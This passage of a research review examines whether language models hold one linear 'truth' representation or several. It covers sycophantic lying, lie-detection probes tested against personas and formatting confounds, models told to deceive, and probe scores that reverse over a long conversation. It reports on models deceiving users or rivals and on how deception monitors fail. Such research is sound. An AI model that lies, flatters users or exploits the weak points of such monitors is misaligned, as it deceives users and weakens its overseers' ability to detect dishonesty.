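The specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. This means the odds rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. When the model already strongly favoured the right answer, the changes were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11. When it favoured the wrong answer, there was little effect. The specific directions therefore strengthened the model's preference for answers it already had right but did not correct its mistakes.

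The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, but it had a larger effect on the wrong ones. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction may be enough to monitor a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour seems to require specific ones.

The test was not quite fair to the general direction, as they partly acknowledge. All the questions were factual, as were many of the datasets used to find the specific directions, but the general direction also had to work for sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds of the right answer even more than the general direction did, so the general direction may have done harm because it had to cover sycophancy. Marks and Tegmark had more success with a narrower shared direction, the one from sentences about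 cities that changed a model's answers about Spanish words.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

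*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that base and post-trained models have very similar truth directions, and that a direction found in one can be used to steer the other. Together with the earlier result on sycophantic lying, this suggests that post-training mostly preserves the truth direction for ordinary statements but moves sycophantic lying away from it.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That seems premature, since their main chat model was rarely sycophantic. They also found the drop in two Qwen models only when they restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly.

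Part of the drop may also come from the probes, because Ying and colleagues trained a separate one for each base and chat model. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 versions of a system prompt, the AUROCs on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once and left unchanged, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on all 14, so most of the variation came from retraining. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to the chat model would be a useful check.

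Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a closer connection between sycophancy and ordinary falsehood. A model's attention works through many parallel units called heads. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users who were right and users who were wrong. Typically, about two-thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with users' mistakes 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy on factual statements stayed about the same.

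Pandey's probes also transferred better than those of Ying and colleagues. Pandey trained them to tell whether a user was wrong and tested them on ordinary true and false statements. Their AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth. Further training cut sycophancy in Mistral-7B from 28% to 2% but barely changed the transfer AUROC, from 0.844 to 0.836. A model can therefore become much less sycophantic without much changing how its representations of sycophancy and falsehood are related.

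Pandey attributes the poorer transfer in other studies to probes that overfit to one task, but a difference in what the probes detect may matter more. Pandey recorded activations at the end of the user's message, before the model replied, and labelled only whether the user was wrong. This is close to judging whether an ordinary statement is true. Ying and colleagues used activations from the model's reply and labelled whether the model had given up its own answer. A model's activations could encode that the user is wrong without encoding that its own reply is false.

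The model may sometimes have given in because the expert persuaded it. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that changes its mind because of it isn't lying. Ying and colleagues treated the model's answer before the expert spoke as its belief, so they gave persuasion and flattery the same label. Their sycophancy probe might have learned to detect only that the expert had contradicted the model's first answer. In that case, a probe trained on ordinary truth should transfer poorly, since a probe that detects beliefs should score a sincere new answer as true.

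### A shared feature or a sum

The joint probe could succeed because every domain shares a feature, or because its weights add together separate signals from each. A shared feature better explains the results for the five kinds of truth, because a probe trained only on definitions works almost perfectly on the empirical examples, even though it couldn't have learned a separate signal from them. The erasure results suggest that this feature may consist of several partly shared directions. It may also track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how widely people accept a claim.

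For sycophantic lying and the expectation-inverted set, the joint probe succeeded only after training on labelled examples of both. A probe could achieve the same success by adding separate signals, as the four-dimensional example showed. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why steering the model along the general direction worked badly. On this account, the model uses the specific directions, and the general one exists only because a probe can add them up.

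Azizian and colleagues found that adding separate probes matches joint training. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because partly shared directions add up just as well. The chat model's AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lying suggests some overlap with ordinary truth, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 by the formula in the follow-up.

In a better test, researchers would collect many kinds of lies, such as flattering a user's essay, hiding a coding mistake, bluffing in a game and denying having broken an instruction. They would then hold out each kind in turn, like domain C in the four-dimensional example. If lies share a feature, a joint probe should do better on the held-out kind as its training becomes more varied. If the probe only adds separate signals, it should stay near chance unless the held-out kind closely resembles one of the others.

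They could then use the same direction to steer the model on the kind of lying they had left out. If this made its answers there more honest, the direction would be very unlikely to be just a sum of signals from other domains. If the probe detected the unfamiliar lies but steering had no effect, the model would probably have a shared signal for lying that doesn't affect what it writes.

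## Why training would produce one truth feature or several

Nobody tells a language model which sentences in its training text are true. The text contains claims that vaccines are safe and claims that they cause cancer, and the model has to predict both. It will learn to represent whether a claim is true only if doing so improves its predictions, and it will represent truth the same way for every subject only if something in the text or the model connects those subjects.

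### How truth helps with prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If a web page states that the moon landing was a hoax, the next sentence is more likely than usual to state that the earth is flat. A model that has classified the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second.

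To work out how much this is worth, they invented very short texts, each made of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, capital of Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that knows the facts but ignores whether the first attribute was correct has to hedge on the second. If there are very many possible attributes, taking the first one into account reduces the model's average prediction error on the second by

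H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The saving is a full bit when half of the texts are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker than it looks. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the annotators were labelling whether an event happened according to the article. In a true report that a minister did not resign, the resignation counts as false, so the clustering may show only that articles about cancelled plans mention several things that didn't happen.

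A test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model completed sentences about which languages people speak, and the right answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the model's truth direction to its activations raised the right answer's probability, even after false sentences. The model had evidently learned to predict that false sentences would be followed by more false ones.

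### A truth signal in one layer

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer model on their invented texts and examined how it distinguished true from false. When the model processes a subject, the layer adds the memorised attribute to its running sum and subtracts the subject. When the model processes an attribute, the layer adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts the attribute.

| Text | On reading the subject | On reading the attribute | Left over |
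|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France, Paris | + Paris − capital of France | + capital of France − Paris | nothing |
| capital of France, Rome | + Paris − capital of France | + capital of Italy − Rome | all four terms |

A linear probe can't use this difference yet. The numbers representing the false texts "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris" add up to the same totals as those representing the true texts "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome". Any linear score therefore gives the false pair the same total as the true pair, so it can't rank both true texts above both false ones.

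The model next applies layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales every activation to the same length. Suppose that the activation also contains two entries of size 1, whether the text is true or false: one for the latest word and one for its position. The previous layer averages over the two words so far, so each of the four terms left over for the false text has size ½. The activation then has length √2 for the true text and √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3 for the false one. Dividing by these lengths changes the position entry from 1 in both cases to 0.71 for the true text and 0.58 for the false one. A probe that uses only this entry can now separate the true text from the false one.

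The same operation helps the model predict. After a true statement nothing is left over, so rescaling makes the entry for the next answer larger and the model more confident. After the false statement in "capital of France, Rome, capital of Japan", the leftover "Paris" is as strong as "Tokyo", so the model is undecided between them.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model on texts that covered 512 subjects and were 99% true, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute with great confidence even after a false statement. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, and the model became less confident after false statements at about the same time. This order makes sense because a model must learn a fact before it can detect a mismatch with it. The signal took longer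 to appear with 99.9% true texts and never appeared with only true texts, which fits the formula, since H(1) is zero.

The results are less tidy in a real model, Pythia-6.9B, which Ravfogel and colleagues examined at different points in its training. The share of test facts it had memorised rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 66% at step 20,000 and 88% at the end, while the AUROC of a truth probe rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and then 0.83. The two may have risen together because training kept introducing new facts. The researchers also found no evidence that layer normalisation produces the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. So although the one-layer model shows that prediction alone can create a truth direction, large models probably compute theirs differently.

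### From one relation to many

All of this concerns a single relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small models on ordinary English sentences and got similar results. But they used one relation at a time and left open whether a signal learned for one would work for another.

The mechanism gives some reason to expect one truth feature. The probe in the example reads an entry that has nothing to do with France or capitals, so any kind of mismatch could change it. However, France has a capital, a currency and a language, and a model that has stored all three must first select the one the sentence is about. If it looks up different relations at different layers, the mismatches will also appear at different layers, which could produce several signals.

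The incentive to connect two subjects also depends on how often texts discuss both and how often their claims match in truth. To extend the calculation above, suppose a text makes a claim about finance and then one about medicine. Half of the claims on each subject are true, and the two claims in a text are both true or both false with probability a. Knowing whether the financial claim is true then saves 1 − H(a) bits on the medical one. The saving is 1 bit if the two always match, 0.19 bits if they match three times in four, and zero if they match half the time. If they always match but only one medical text in a hundred mentions finance, the average saving is 0.01 bits per medical claim.

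### Truthful speakers

Whether claims on different subjects are both true or both false depends largely on who makes them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, 2023) point out that no source is right about everything, so a model with a general notion of truth must connect sources that are right about different things. They suggest that the model groups these sources by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and they call such a group a truthful persona.

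Joshi and colleagues tested this with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with the name of its speaker. In one set of training data, two speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another set, each speaker was truthful about a different group of operators. The researchers trained small models on each set, then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether a model's answer would be true. The probes did better on the other half when the training data included speakers who were mostly truthful about every operator. Without such speakers, the results varied widely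 from run to run.

Another experiment introduced a speaker who had been truthful about three operators and had never used the fourth. If the training data contained consistently truthful speakers, the model also gave true answers for this speaker on the fourth operator. Without such speakers, it gave false answers, because the most similar speaker in the data was wrong about that operator. The model had seen true answers for every operator in both cases, but only the first gave it a reason to treat them as the same kind of answer. This is the clearest demonstration that the make-up of the training text can determine whether truth generalises, though it comes from tiny models that were told who was speaking.

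The evidence from a real model is mixed. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. But as they note, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned mainly to reject what a question assumes. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

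A model that recognises reliable speakers by their style may also track what *sounds* true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this at many points in the training of the OLMo3 models. They showed a model obvious truths and falsehoods, labelled as such, and then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that Mercury's day is longer than its year. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell during training rather than improving steadily.

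The models' handling of personas was just as unstable. Wen and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model about a hundred unremarkable facts about Hitler without naming him. From two trillion training tokens onwards, the model could name him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the model, and that which ones prevail depends on recent training text. They measured answers rather than activations, so the models may have had a stable truth signal but used it only some of the time.

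### Similar shapes in different places

Subjects differ in vocabulary but may share more abstract structure, much as languages do. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why models represent a sentence and its translation similarly. Doshi and colleagues invented pairs of languages whose sentences are generated by a tree of rules. The upper levels, which stand for meaning, are the same in both languages, while the lower levels, for words and grammar, differ. The best way to predict the next symbol is to work up from the symbols to the abstract levels and then back down. Models should therefore represent translations most similarly in their middle layers, and Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in models trained on the invented languages. OLMo-3-7B shows the same pattern for English and Polish.

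However, a probe may fail to transfer despite this similarity. If one of two identical maps is rotated, the distances between towns stay the same, but an arrow that points north on one map points somewhere else on the other. Doshi and colleagues found that two languages can likewise have representations of the same shape without sharing directions. The shape came from the common rules alone, and appeared even in two models that had each learned only one of the languages. A probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the model's training text included sentences that mixed the two. The amount of text needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing, so a model with 1% mixing needed ten times as much text as one with 10%. Without any mixing, more text hardly helped.

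If the same holds for truth, a model could represent truth in chemistry and in ethics in the same way but along different directions, because few texts discuss both. This is a conjecture, since the theory is about languages and nobody seems to have tested it on truth. The comparison also has a weakness, because English texts on chemistry and ethics share most of their words, including "not", "because" and "true", and these may connect the two subjects much as mixed sentences connect two languages.

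### What favours separate signals

These results suggest four conditions under which a model would be more likely to represent truth in several ways, though the strength of the evidence varies considerably.

Subjects may be poorly connected in the training text, either because they seldom appear together or because people who are right about one are often wrong about the other. Joshi and colleagues showed that inconsistent speakers have this effect in tiny models, and Doshi and colleagues showed that a lack of mixed text has the same effect for invented languages. The effect remains a conjecture for truth in large models. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same documents about two subjects, adding texts that discuss both subjects for only one of the models, and comparing how well truth probes transfer between the subjects in each model.

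The model may recall some answers and compute others. Poulis and colleagues have shown that this difference affects where truth signals appear, with the signal for sums emerging in later layers than the one for simple facts. It is less clear whether the signals' directions also differ once both are present, and the successful transfer from simple equations to cities suggests that they need not. Vicidomini studied only recalled facts, in fourteen models with fewer than four billion parameters, but registered a prediction about computed ones and plans to compare pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", which differ only in the operation.

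Vicidomini found a truth direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and measured the angles between them. The pattern of angles was similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise, so the differences between relations are not accidents of a particular training run. On this basis, Vicidomini expects the direction for arithmetic to fit the pattern, but less closely than the directions for recalled relations do. If the arithmetic direction were at right angles to all the others, that would be good evidence that models mark recalled and computed truths separately.

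Weak knowledge may also spread the truth signal across more dimensions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared a single direction, taken from the differences between paired true and false sentences, with a full probe that could use any combination of dimensions. The full probe's AUROC was higher by 0.051 on common facts and by 0.062 on obscure ones. The gap grew to 0.203 on a mixture of obscure facts and TruthfulQA, so mixing materials mattered far more than obscurity. Vicidomini also claims that the gap shrinks within each model family as the models know more, but the reported figures don't support this. The larger Granite model knew more than the smaller one but had a slightly larger gap, and the Gemma model that knew slightly less had a much smaller gap than the other Gemma model.

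A simpler effect of weak knowledge is better established. If a model doesn't know the facts, a direction fitted to them is mostly noise, so it will look different from every other direction. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of the 33 relations passed a basic test of whether truth was readable. When Vicidomini repeated the measurements with new samples of sentences, the old and new patterns of angles correlated at 0.59 for all 33 relations but at 0.91 for those 13. Some reports of separate truth directions may therefore reflect missing knowledge.

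Post-training might separate signals by rewarding a model for saying different things in different settings. If users prefer agreement, a model can get more reward by representing what the user wants to hear as well as what is true. Ying and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this: probes for ordinary truth detect sycophantic lying less well in chat models than in base models. But they did not vary the rewards, so some other part of post-training may explain the difference.

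Such rewards also need not split the truth signal. In the invented arithmetic, Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer from a model's activations just before it replied, whichever kind of speaker it was imitating. They read the true answer with at least 92% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then chosen one. Post-training could change that choice without changing the truth signal. This apparently happened in Jayabahu's game, where a single probe could still read the secret number after the model had learned to lie to rivals.

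### Do the breaks fall where pluralists would put them?

Truth signals mostly don't split along the lines pluralists draw between subjects. As the counting results showed, the signals can separate within a single subject and hold together across subjects that pluralists keep apart. Probes trained on empirical facts work on ethics, logic and fiction, but fail when a model gives in to a user or plays a dishonest person. Pluralism doesn't explain these failures, because pluralists don't think that "water boils at 100°C" becomes true in a different way when someone says it to please an expert.

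One possible exception is a partly shared direction that Ying and colleagues found for ethical, definitional and logical truth. A pluralist who thinks that all three consist in coherence, while empirical truth consists in correspondence, might welcome this grouping. But the statistical fit produced many overlapping groups, and it would be easy to find a philosophical reason for almost any of them.

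So a list of the ways of being true is a poor guide to a model's truth directions. This is little evidence against pluralism, because the model learned about truth from how people write. People use the same word, "true", for moral, legal and physical claims, deny them with the same "not", and combine them as premises in the same argument. Wright and Lynch can accept this because they are pluralists about the property of truth, not the concept. If monists and pluralists expect people to write the same things, we can't tell which of them is right by studying a model trained on that writing.

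The shared signal may track how common or widely accepted a claim is, rather than whether it is true. In the invented texts of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject, so a model trained in the same way on a popular misconception would mark it as true. The ethical examples that Ying and colleagues used, such as telling a jury the correct information, may also have only wide acceptance in common with facts about boiling water.

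The results bear more directly on the view that the *word* "true" has different meanings in different subjects. If it did, we would have some reason to expect a model to represent those meanings separately. A signal that works for both ethics and physics is therefore evidence against that view, but only mild evidence, because the meanings might overlap enough for one signal to work for all of them.

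Finding a separate signal for moral truth wouldn't support pluralism either, since the model might have learned it only because moral and scientific claims come from different texts. It would be more interesting to find that a truth signal is strong in chemistry, where sources tend to agree, and faint in comedy, where they don't. Even then, Dodd could again attribute the difference to the subject matter rather than to truth.

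## Truth within a role or a story, and statements neither true nor false

A language model can write as an ancient astronomer and state that the Sun goes round the Earth, then return to its usual assistant character and state the opposite. The two statements are about the same subject but are made from different standpoints. This dependence on standpoint doesn't imply that there are several ways of being true.

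### Ways of being true and standpoints

Contextualists about a kind of sentence hold that sentences of that kind express different claims in different settings. "It is raining" is about Oslo when someone says it in Oslo and about Cairo when someone says it in Cairo, so it can be true in one city and false in the other. Relativists hold that a single claim can be true when assessed from one standpoint and false when assessed from another. If Ann likes liquorice and Ben doesn't, a relativist may say that "liquorice is tasty" is true relative to Ann's taste and false relative to Ben's, and that neither of them is mistaken.

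Neither view implies pluralism. A relativist can hold that there is only one truth property, truth relative to a standpoint, and that it works the same way for taste, law and physics. Pluralism doesn't require relativism either, since a pluralist can hold that sums and reports are true in different ways but from every standpoint.

The astronomer's claim about the Sun is false, and "true for the astronomer" means only that the astronomer believes it, so role-play doesn't require relativism about astronomy. Stories fit contextualism better, because someone who says "Peter Pan can fly" usually means that he can fly in the story. In both cases, a reader has to keep track of whose beliefs or which world a sentence is about, and so does a model that predicts such text. A linear probe's formula has no term for the standpoint, so its training examples determine which standpoint it follows, often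 by accident.

### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a lie-detection probe follows the character that a model is playing or the default assistant. The study collected 8,916 responses from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. It used 15 personas, of which five were from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five were fictional, such as a wizard and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five were historical, such as a medieval physician. A short prompt, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", described each persona without telling the model how to answer.

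For each persona, the models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts. They answered every question twice, once in the role and once as the default assistant. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the assistant said the landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

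The researchers define a model's default belief as what the default assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to check that the assistant had such a belief. They count as a lie any statement that contradicts the default belief, even if the persona would agree with it. They dropped every question that the assistant got wrong, so the default belief and the facts match throughout the dataset. A probe's high score on this dataset therefore can't show whether it is tracking the default belief or the facts.

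They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Most seemed to work on Llama, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. To prevent this, they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the model had given each one while playing the role.

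They also built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it.

- Likelihood: the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all of them answered wrongly, another wrong answer is far more probable than a right one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and states that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief.
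- Compliance: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one as "[11]", which obeys it.

The AUROCs for Llama were as follows, with the probes described by their training material.

| Training material | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
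| Simple facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
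| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell the most, from 0.90 to 0.33, when both answers followed the persona's prompt. It scored 0.99 when both followed the assistant's prompt, so the persona caused the drop, not the use of ready-made answers.

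Nearly all the earlier probes failed on compliance, scoring false answers that obeyed the formatting rule above true answers that broke it. This is surprising for the probe trained on plain statements, because its training data contained no instructions and so its labels can't have taught it about compliance. Perhaps the model represents false answers and badly formatted ones similarly because both are bad answers.

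### What the new probe learned

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. In one example, they tell the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O, but still label "Yes" as "honest". The truthful answer in these added examples is both disobedient and improbable, so a probe that relied on obedience or probability would misclassify them.

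The perfect score on compliance is therefore not very surprising, as they acknowledge. The likelihood test is also easier than it looks, because the prompt states the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that answer. The persona results are more impressive, since the training set contained no personas. The new probe was the only one to score at least 0.90 on all three models with both separate and shared prompts. On Gemma 3 with a shared prompt, though, the probe trained on 130,000 replies did slightly better, scoring 0.93 to the new probe's 0.90.

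Much of the improvement on personas came simply from reading the activation at a different token. The version trained on plain facts read it at a statement's final token. Reading it at the special token that ends the assistant's reply raised the AUROC with a shared prompt from 0.61 to 0.90, before the researchers added any orders to answer wrongly. Adding those orders raised it to 0.98 and made a much larger difference on compliance.

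On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special sets but had an AUROC of 0.17 on personas with a shared prompt. Other confounds remain, and style may be one of them. The true answers under the persona's prompt came from the default assistant and sound like it ("overwhelming evidence and expert consensus"), while the false ones sound like a conspiracy theorist or a wizard. A probe could separate them by detecting whether the model had stayed in character. A further test could include questions that the flat-earther gets right, such as whether Paris is in France. A probe that follows the facts should accept those answers despite the flat-earther's voice.

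The new probe did worst on fictional personas in every model. With a shared prompt, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was 0.89 on Llama but 0.69 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one.

### Is a model in a role lying?

An actor who confesses to a murder on stage isn't lying, because the confession is not an assertion. Likewise, a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request isn't necessarily lying when it writes that the Earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* concedes that such replies are not clear examples of deception. It counts them as lies for safety reasons, because a user sees the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. This is a good reason to flag the content, but it gives less support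 for calling the content dishonest.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives an example from Dungeons & Dragons that helps distinguish a player from her character. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at bards and thinks life was better before they were allowed into court. Roberta herself wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time, and she has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. Callum, who plays a bard, can use all this to predict what the Queen will do without thinking that Roberta dislikes bards. If a model's default assistant relates to its personas roughly as Roberta relates to the Queen, it can say something false in a role and still be perfectly honest.

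The analogy assumes that everyone knows about the game. If a company uses a hidden prompt to make its chatbot play a medieval physician, a customer who asks whether bleeding will help a fever may take the reply as medical advice. The model could compute the same activations for a user who wrote the prompt as a joke, and a probe for default belief would then give both replies the same score. Such a probe can detect that a reply contradicts what the assistant would otherwise state, but whether the reply is a lie also depends on what the model is using it to do, such as joining in a joke or giving medical advice.

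### Instructions and premises

A simple instruction to deceive changes a model's activations, even without an elaborate role. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False". Llama-3.1-8B correctly labeled 97% of simple affirmative statements when instructed to be truthful and 10% when instructed to be deceptive. Under either instruction, a probe could predict the answer from the activation just before it.

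Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives deceptive prompts and that later layers switch the answer. The evidence is thin, because they trained a separate probe for each instruction and used the answer the model was about to give as the label. A probe trained this way on the deceptive prompts may detect only that the model is about to write "False".

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many simpler features, and found that the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions differed most around layers 10 to 16. Truthful and neutral instructions produced nearly identical averages. But a shift in the average may represent the instruction itself and leave the truth direction unchanged.

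Other effects of context are desirable. "The children are wet" has no truth value until we know which children are meant, and becomes likely after "four children are playing in some water". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to such premises in Llama 2 and OLMo, two older model families. One probe, trained on answers to science questions without premises, gave correct answers an average probability of 0.78 after a supporting premise, and gave incorrect answers 0.24 after a premise that counted against them. Without a premise, the average was 0.50.

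This is a reasonable response to evidence, but an unrelated premise, or a string of random characters, typically changed the same probe's score by about as much as the real premise did, when neither should have changed it at all. Training on examples with premises reduced the problem without removing it.

Schouten and colleagues then pushed a premise's activation towards falsity along the truth direction. The probability of a conclusion it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of one it contradicted rose. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to reason from one sentence to another. Post-training also seems to affect the standpoint. When a prompt described a true premise as "incorrect", the post-trained version of OLMo tended to follow the prompt more than the base model did. A probe on such a model may measure what follows from the text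 so far, rather than what the model would state without it.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context generally increased the separation between true and false statements, and that relevant context usually changed the truth direction more than random context did.

### When the verdict reverses in conversation

The largest shifts come from long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a game of "opposite day", in which the user asks Gemma 3 27B to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, a probe trained on ordinary questions scored false answers above true ones. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer, so they added opposite-day examples with factual labels to its training data,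 as von Klinski and colleagues later did with examples in which the model is ordered to answer wrongly.

The improved probe still reversed in a conversation where the model appears to describe the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe came to score false answers on that topic higher than true ones, while its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the "factual" answers there are more open to dispute.

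For both conversations, the researchers replayed existing scripts as though Gemma had written its side. A conversation that Gemma did take part in gave similar results. Science-fiction stories that the model appeared to have written at the user's request had much less effect. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's output swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

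Lampinen and colleagues interpret all this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. The swings in the argument support this interpretation, since it would be strange for a model to change its beliefs about consciousness with every reply. The weak effect of stories suggests that it matters whether the model speaks as a character or only writes about one.

Two differences might explain why the earlier probe failed when the later one worked so well on personas, even though both were trained on examples where the truth conflicts with the expected answer. The personas came from a one-line prompt and a single question, whereas the conversations built up over many turns, and the two probes read different tokens. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that long conversations are a gap in their evidence. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether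 the default belief is still readable there.

The swings could come from one truth signal that the model sets according to the current speaker. They could also come from two signals, one for the speaker's beliefs and one for the model's own, if the probe had learned a mixture of them. The sums about Nora are evidence for two signals. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on simple facts as chat replies had an AUROC of 0.000, so it always scored the answer Nora believed above the correct one. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the same examples. Both read the token at the end of the reply, though perhaps at different layers. A single signal set according to the speaker couldn't produce both results, so the model must have encoded whether the answer was correct separately from whether it agreed with Nora or with the prompt.

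These signals represent different standpoints on the same arithmetic, and nothing about them suggests that 42 and 13 are right in different ways. The ordinary truth probes of Ying and colleagues failed on falsehoods that users expected from a dishonest character, and those falsehoods may have involved a similar split between standpoints.

### A third answer for the probe

All these experiments assume that a statement is either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third label, "neither", for statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They invented the names, so the models could not have learned anything about them. They mixed these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

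They trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, a second for false statements, and a third for "neither" statements. A final step turns the three scores into probabilities. Each probe uses every token of a sentence, because a statement may become true or false before its end. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, this combination did better than ordinary two-way probes and transferred better between subjects. The two-way probes could abstain, but they often confidently labelled the invented statements as true or false.

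Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "is true" and "is false" directions were not opposites, and conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood along a single axis. That doesn't follow, as an example in two dimensions shows. Let true statements have activations at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The first dimension alone separates true from false. The probes in this study put their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, which here gives

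is true: w = (1, −1)

is false: w = (−1, −1)

The first classifier scores true statements 1 and all others −1, and the second does the same for false statements. Both classify every statement correctly. Their weights are at right angles because each classifier must also exclude the invented statements, not because truth and falsehood have separate axes.

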